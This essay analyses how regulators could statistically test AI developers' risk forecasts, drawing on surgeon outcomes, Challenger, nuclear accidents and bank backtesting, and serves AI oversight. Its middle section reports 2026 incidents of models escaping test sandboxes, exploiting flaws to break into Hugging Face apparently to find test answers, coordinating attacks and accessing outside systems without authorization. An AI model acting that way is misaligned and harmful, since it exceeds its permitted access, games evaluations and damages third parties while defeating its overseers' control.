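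A surgeon who removes nine bowel cancers a year could have double the normal death rate for most of a career before anyone could show it. Neuburger told 2 Minute Medicine that this could "lead to false complacency" (*low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*). Patients who see that a surgeon's results are "within the expected range" will probably take it as good news, but it may only mean that the surgeon doesn't operate often.

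Being flagged isn't conclusive either. Suppose one surgeon in 20 really has twice the average death rate, and the test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2.5% of the others. Then more than a third of the flagged surgeons would be average ones who had bad luck.

For specialties with few operations, the researchers recommended combining three or five years of data, but warned that a surgeon's skill can change over that time (Healio, 2013). Even five years would give the typical bowel surgeon only 45 operations, a quarter of the number needed. The researchers also suggested measuring outcomes that happen more often than death, and reporting on the whole surgical team or hospital when individual surgeons operate too rarely (London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*).

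The first resembles Abaluck's validation events and the second resembles pooling developers, and both have the drawbacks described earlier.

Publication went ahead anyway. Three years later, BMJ's *Current system unlikely to pick up surgeons with above average patient death rates* (2016) described a new study of three high-risk and three low-risk procedures. The researchers again warned of a false sense of security.

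### One lost Space Shuttle

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on the program's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and management gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

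| | Management (1 in 100,000) | Engineers (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first 24 flights are safe | 99.98% | 79% |
| Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | 0.025% | 22% |

Twenty-four safe flights over almost five years were very weak evidence for management's figure, with a Bayes factor of 1.3. The loss on the 25th flight changed the overall Bayes factor to 786 in favor of the engineers' figure. Someone who had started out 99% sure of management's figure and given the engineers' figure the other 1% should now have been 89% sure of the engineers' figure.

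One event was enough to separate the two estimates because they differed a thousandfold. It is almost no help in separating estimates that are closer together. In 2011, NASA safety analysts reassessed the early flights using what they had since learned, and estimated that the risk at the time of Challenger was about 1 in 10. A first loss on the 25th flight is almost exactly as likely at 1 in 10 as at 1 in 100, so it could not show whether the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of ten. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two Shuttles. If the risk had been constant, that record would barely favor 1 in 50 over 1 in 100, with a Bayes factor of 1.04.

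NASA grounded the fleet for 32 months and redesigned the booster rocket joint that had failed. But it could have learned before the accident that its managers and engineers disagreed, by asking both groups as Feynman did afterwards. It could also have looked at the track record of earlier rockets. Feynman's appendix cites a safety officer who had studied almost 2,900 flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Even after allowing for early mistakes and for the extra care taken with the Shuttle, Feynman thought NASA probably couldn't achieve a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000.

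An AI regulator could do something similar by confidentially asking a developer's technical staff for their own estimates. If the staff said 10% and the company said 0.1%, the regulator would have grounds for an inquiry without waiting for an event. Staff can be wrong too, and some might exaggerate a risk to win an internal argument.

### Which nuclear accidents count?

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by listing the ways a plant's equipment could fail and combining their probabilities. In 1975, a large U.S. government study put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Other commonly used figures are 1 in 10,000, a U.S. safety benchmark, and 1 in 100,000 or less for newer designs.

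By the time of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, about 440 power reactors were operating and the world had accumulated roughly 14,500 reactor-years of experience. There had been three well-known accidents with core melts: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the count is either three accidents or five reactors. With a Poisson distribution, the chances of a record at least this bad are:

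| Stated chance per reactor per year | Expected core melts by 2011 | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.45 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.73 | 3.7% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% | about 1 in 2 million |

The record rules out an average meltdown risk of 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year for the reactors that were running, whether Fukushima counts as one event or three. Whether it also rules out 1 in 10,000 depends on that choice. Counting Fukushima as three events, for a total of five, exaggerates the evidence because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors. But counting it as one, for a total of three, ignores a real failure of the estimates, which mostly treated each reactor separately and so missed the chance of several melting together.

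People also disagree about which accidents belong on the list, and the choice can determine whether the same estimate looks acceptable or absurd. Some lists include partial melts at early or experimental power reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and reach about a dozen. With 12 events, even an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is not credible. Defenders of the industry's estimates would rather remove Chernobyl, since Western regulators would never have licensed its design. That leaves two accidents, and at 1 in 20,000 the chance of two or more is about 16%, which is too high to cast much doubt on the estimate.

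The physicist Suvrat Raju made this comparison using Bayesian methods in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2016). He concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's figures with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied between regions and improved over time. This is convincing for the very low figures but less so for 1 in 10,000. The record of old reactors also can't directly test a figure for a new design that has hardly run.

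This much evidence took more than 50 years to accumulate, with an average of one accident every 19 years. After Three Mile Island, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to study "precursors", lesser failures that could have led to a core melt, so that it could estimate the risk without waiting for more accidents. For each precursor, analysts estimate the chance that further equipment failures would have turned it into a melt. A plant that loses its backup power for a day might count as a thousandth of an accident. The first report, in 1982, covered U.S. plants from 1969 to 1979 and estimated a rate between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year, at least 30 times higher than the 1975 study's estimate. The industry disputed the result.

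Precursors provide data much sooner than accidents do, but risk estimates based on them depend on the same kind of model that the regulator is trying to check. Such models hardly exist yet for AI. An analyst can look up how often a diesel generator fails to start, but nobody has comparable statistics on how often an AI agent that gets around its monitoring goes on to do serious damage.

### What carries over to AI

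The next table uses the same standard to show how long it would take to catch a threefold understatement in each of these cases, if outcomes are independent. As before, the stated probabilities must add up to about three expected bad outcomes.

| Reporter | Outcomes per year | Stated chance of a bad outcome | Stated expected count per year | Years to catch k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart surgeon | 128 operations | 2.7% | 3.5 | 0.9 |
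| A bank | 250 trading days | 1% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| A bowel cancer surgeon | 9 operations | 5.1% | 0.46 | 7 |
| An AI developer in the reference case | 4 forecasts | 3.3% | 0.13 | 23 |
| The Shuttle engineers | 4.5 flights | 1% | 0.045 | 67 |
| All the world's power reactors | 440 reactor-years | 1 in 20,000 | 0.022 | 140 |

Supervisors can test banks' risk forecasts mainly because every trading day produces a new outcome. These outcomes are also easy to settle, since the day's loss either exceeded the stated figure or didn't. An AI developer would have fewer outcomes to score, like a surgeon who rarely operates, and they would be harder to settle.

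But the rules fix a bank's probability at 1%, and the bank states the size of loss that goes with it. An AI regulator could copy this for anything that developers can count often. It might ask each developer for the weekly number of unauthorized agent actions that it expects to exceed only 5% of the time. That would give 2.6 expected exceptions a year, about the same as for a bank, so a threefold understatement would take a little over a year to catch. The developer could still cheat by monitoring its agents less closely, so the regulator would need access to the logs. The regulator could also copy the rule that a missing figure counts as an exception. These checks would show whether a developer knows how its own systems behave, but they wouldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe.

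The Basel zones would also work on a short record if the regulator is willing to act on weak evidence. If a developer states a 3.3% risk for each of four events a year, the Committee's method for setting the boundaries would start the yellow zone at two events over five years and the red zone at five. The developer would have a 61% chance of reaching at least the yellow zone if the true risk is 10% (k = 3), and a 14% chance if 3.3% is right. A 14% chance of a false alarm is far too high for a fine or a ban, but acceptable if the first step is to ask the developer to explain the events and to plan for a somewhat higher risk until it does. The red zone would be of little use, because even at k = 3 the developer has only a 4% chance of reaching it.

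The banks' record also shows the danger of relying on a good average, because their figures were too cautious for years and then, within months, far too low. An AI developer's risk could change just as fast when it releases a more capable model, and five quiet years with older models would be weak evidence about the new one. Begley and colleagues' results suggest that forecasts need the closest scrutiny when an honest figure would hurt the reporter most. Banks are in that position when capital is short, and an AI developer might be in it in the weeks before a major release, when a high forecast could delay the launch.

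## How many developers and scorable events there are in 2026

The reference case assumes five developers, each with four scorable events a year. Five developers is about right for 2026. The number of events is much harder to estimate, because it ranges from none to several dozen a year depending on what counts as scorable. No developer appears to publish the probabilities that a regulator would need to score.

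### Between four and twelve developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. These policies describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The list leaves out Mistral and every Chinese developer, so it doesn't include every company that trains advanced models.

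California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on a smaller group, the "large frontier developers" that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as examples. Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI probably pass the revenue test too, but outsiders can't always tell who has trained a large enough model. The group probably has between four and eight members. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), treats which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces in applying the law.

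### Why "low" cannot be scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria taken from older high-risk industries. One criterion was whether a company defines the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, and every company scored below 25% on it. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. xAI and Magic rely more on quantitative benchmarks than most of the others, but a benchmark score measures what a model can do, not the chance that something goes wrong.

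European rules don't require numerical risk estimates either. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but it accepts qualitative estimates such as "moderate".

Anthropic has published a series of verbal risk ratings. In 2025 it rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 models as "very low but not negligible", according to METR's review (2025). Its August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A regulator can see from this which way the company thinks the risk is moving, but can't calculate an optimism factor without a stated probability.

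Suppose a developer rates the probability of four new events each year as "low" for five years, and two of the 20 events happen. If "low" meant 1%, an honest developer would see two or more happen only 1.7% of the time. If it meant 10%, that would happen 61% of the time. The developer can therefore make a damning record look ordinary by saying afterwards that "low" meant 10%.

A rough number is good enough for these tests, which are far too weak to detect small errors. A developer might object that any number would be false precision, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, do find a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. If developers still refuse to give numbers, the regulator could publish a numerical range for each word in advance and treat "low" as, say, at most 1%.

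At least one company already makes numerical forecasts in private. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing "forecasts of metrics for future models", among other material. These forecasts are about performance rather than harm, but each new model would show whether some of them were right.

### What a regulator could have counted in 2026

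| Candidate event | Examples | Rough number a year, all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | None publicly known | 0 to 1 |
| Theft of a model's weights | Mostly leaks in earlier years | Under 1 |
| Developer's own capability threshold crossed | Anthropic's AI research threshold (November 10) | 1 to 3 |
| Government test passed for the first time | Two simulated networks in Britain | 2 to 4 |
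| Model escapes its test environment or breaks into an outside system | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face (July) | About 8 described separately, or "dozens" |

The numbers in the last column are rough judgments. The bottom row has the most events and shows how hard they are to count.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. A regulator could count this as one incident or count each model that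 took part separately, but it would have to decide which before the forecasts came in.

OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated system when challenged to, then reached the wider internet without being asked. Models at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems. With the visa applications and the false homicide tip that Anthropic disclosed in October, the total is about eight incidents.

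*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The higher figure may include incidents that nobody has described separately, or it may count each affected platform. In either case, the total depends on who looks for incidents and who reports them. KQED points out that the lack of reports from Google DeepMind or xAI doesn't show that they had no incidents.

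Thefts of model weights would be the most useful events in the table, because they are serious and fairly easy to define. But the best-known cases, such as Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, were leaks by people with legitimate access. Such events are too rare for a test that depends on them to finish.

Forecasts about government test results are the easiest to settle. The UK's AI Security Institute runs models against simulated networks and reports how many attempts succeed. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). A newer version of Mythos then became the first to also beat a simulated industrial control network (*Claude Mythos Solves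 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

Each test can have only one first pass, so the number of these events depends on how quickly the institute builds harder tests. Forecasts about every model it examines would give more data. The institute studied more than 30 systems in two years, or about 15 a year. If developers made four pass-or-fail forecasts for each system, and one in ten of those tests were passed, there would be six events a year. These events would be far from independent, though, because The Decoder reports that the institute sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in the models. Like benchmark scores, these tests would not check a developer's forecasts of harm.

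A developer's own thresholds are closer to what a regulator fears, but the developer usually decides whether a model has crossed one. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. That statement can't settle a contract, which needs a yes or a no by the deadline.

### Anthropic's research threshold

The closest case in 2026 to a developer being caught making an optimistic forecast concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. To reach it, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier pace, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

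In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than before, that the threshold had not been met. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR read both versions and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

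Within three months, Anthropic went from saying that it was below the threshold to saying that it had reached it, and an outside reviewer found the first statement too reassuring. This suggests optimism, but it can't be scored because Anthropic gave no probability in August. The November statement would be strong evidence of optimism if Anthropic had put the chance of reaching the threshold by the end of the year at 5%, but it would be unsurprising if Anthropic had privately thought the chance was 60%.

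It is also hard to settle whether the event has happened. Because "expect" is enough, Anthropic can reach the threshold by changing its forecast without observing anything new. Zinner notes that the November filing rests on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress. According to a document dated one day earlier, the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold, which can be true alongside the filing.

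Informed people disagree about the observed part too. In November, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed in July. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

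A scorable version would have to name at least the judge, the measure, the baseline period and the date, as in "METR, with full access, will report by March 1 that its central estimate of the acceleration since October 2025 is at least 2." Even a perfectly defined version would have supplied only one event. If Anthropic had stated 20% and the event had happened, the outcome would favor a threefold understatement over an accurate forecast by 3 to 1, far short of the 20 to 1 used for the betting test.

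### What California and Europe will collect

Under SB 53, large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

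The law defines those incidents narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Lawmakers limited some categories to cases of actual harm before the bill passed, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law covers some dangerous deception by a model, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit it. At a hearing in August, the emergency office therefore said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

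From January 1, 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with only anonymized and aggregated information, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. If the developers' forecasts were also public, outsiders could use the incident total to test the industry's forecasts as a whole, but not any one developer's. The office could test each developer's forecasts, since it receives risk summaries and incident reports under the company's name, but only if the summaries contained numbers, which the law doesn't require. The underlying documents are exempt from public-records requests, so nobody outside the government could check the result.

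Signatories of the EU Code must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include a root cause analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025). New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. One attack could therefore appear in three sets of figures under three definitions. A root cause analysis would help a regulator match the reports and see which incidents had a common cause. But LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

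California may soon get more reports, since the governor's November recommendations include expanding incident reporting. That would help a great deal, but counts from before and after the change would not be directly comparable. If the count rises from one in 2027 to ten in 2028, the cause may be the new definition. Forecasts made under the old definition would have to be scored under it.

### How long the tests would take

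The next table applies the planned test from the single-developer case, with its 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, to three possible yearly event counts. One a year is a generous guess for SB 53 incidents. Ten is slightly more than the number of escapes and intrusions described separately in 2026, and 40 is one reading of "dozens". All three counts assume that the events are independent and split equally among five developers.

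| Events a year, all developers | Industry, k = 3 | Industry, k = 2 | One developer, k = 3 | One developer, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 9 years | 18 years | 45 years | 91 years |
| 10 (middle) | 11 months | 1.8 years | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 40 (high) | 3 months | 5 months | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

The reference case, with two events a year, is close to the low count. If the definition of a scorable event is broad enough, testing a single developer becomes feasible, and at the high count it takes about as long as testing a bank. With eight developers instead of five, each would have fewer events, and the 4.5 years in the middle row would become about seven.

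The high count probably overstates the number of independent events. Several of this year's disclosures came soon after OpenAI's, which suggests that one incident led other companies to search their own logs. If the 40 events arrive in batches of eight, each at one developer and with one cause, there are only five independent batches a year. Catching a single developer with k = 3 then takes nine years instead of one.

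The scoring period has not started, because developers must first state probabilities. A regulator can use the incidents of 2026 to choose definitions and guess base rates, but not to judge any developer's honesty.

### Is it still the same reporter?

AI companies change within months, during the years it takes to build a record. In 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then Astra. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can complete on its own was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). If that pace continued for the 4.5 years in the middle row, task length would grow roughly 3,000-fold.

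Rising danger doesn't by itself invalidate the test, because an honest developer would raise its forecasts as its models became more capable, and the test compares each forecast with its own outcome. But a developer's bias may change. A team that judged chatbots well for five years may be badly wrong about agents that run for days, and its earlier scores would then not show how accurate its new forecasts are.

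Safeguards and people change as well. Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. The company's risk ratings during those months assumed more protection than it had. After the repair, the same method would produce less optimistic estimates, even if nobody at the company had become more honest. Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher left in February, according to Mission Local. Abaluck's AI evaluators would change even more completely, because replacing the underlying model replaces the forecaster.

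A regulator might trust only the last 18 months of a record, which is about three model generations if each lasts six months. At the middle count, it would then have an 80% chance of catching a single developer only if that developer understated the risk about ninefold. At the high count, an understatement of two and a half times would be enough. At the low count, the regulator could not reach an 80% chance however large the understatement, even across the whole industry, because 22% of 18-month periods would have no events.

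A company's bias may well outlast its models, however. A new model doesn't change who loses from a delay, who signs the risk report or how the company treats staff who bring bad news. The banks' forecasts became less reliable when capital was short, which reflects a lasting incentive. There is weak evidence of similar persistence at Anthropic. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Six months and several models later, METR found the public version of the same section too reassuring.

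Two reports are a very small sample, and people outside the company made the second error too. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Neither had a product to sell. A shared underestimate of how fast the field was moving explains the August report about as well as a commercial motive does, and everyone may correct that underestimate once they have seen the November figures.

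An old record is useful only to the extent that the developer's bias persists. Suppose the logarithm of a developer's optimism factor has a correlation of 0.95 from one model generation to the next. After six generations, or three years, the correlation is still 0.74, and knowing the old factor exactly would remove about a third of the uncertainty about the present one. If the correlation is 0.8 per generation, it falls to 0.26 over the same period, and the old factor would remove only about 3% of the uncertainty. Nobody has data to choose between these figures. A regulator could start collecting some by recording who made each forecast, with which method and for which model, to see later whether the errors depended on the company, the team or the model.
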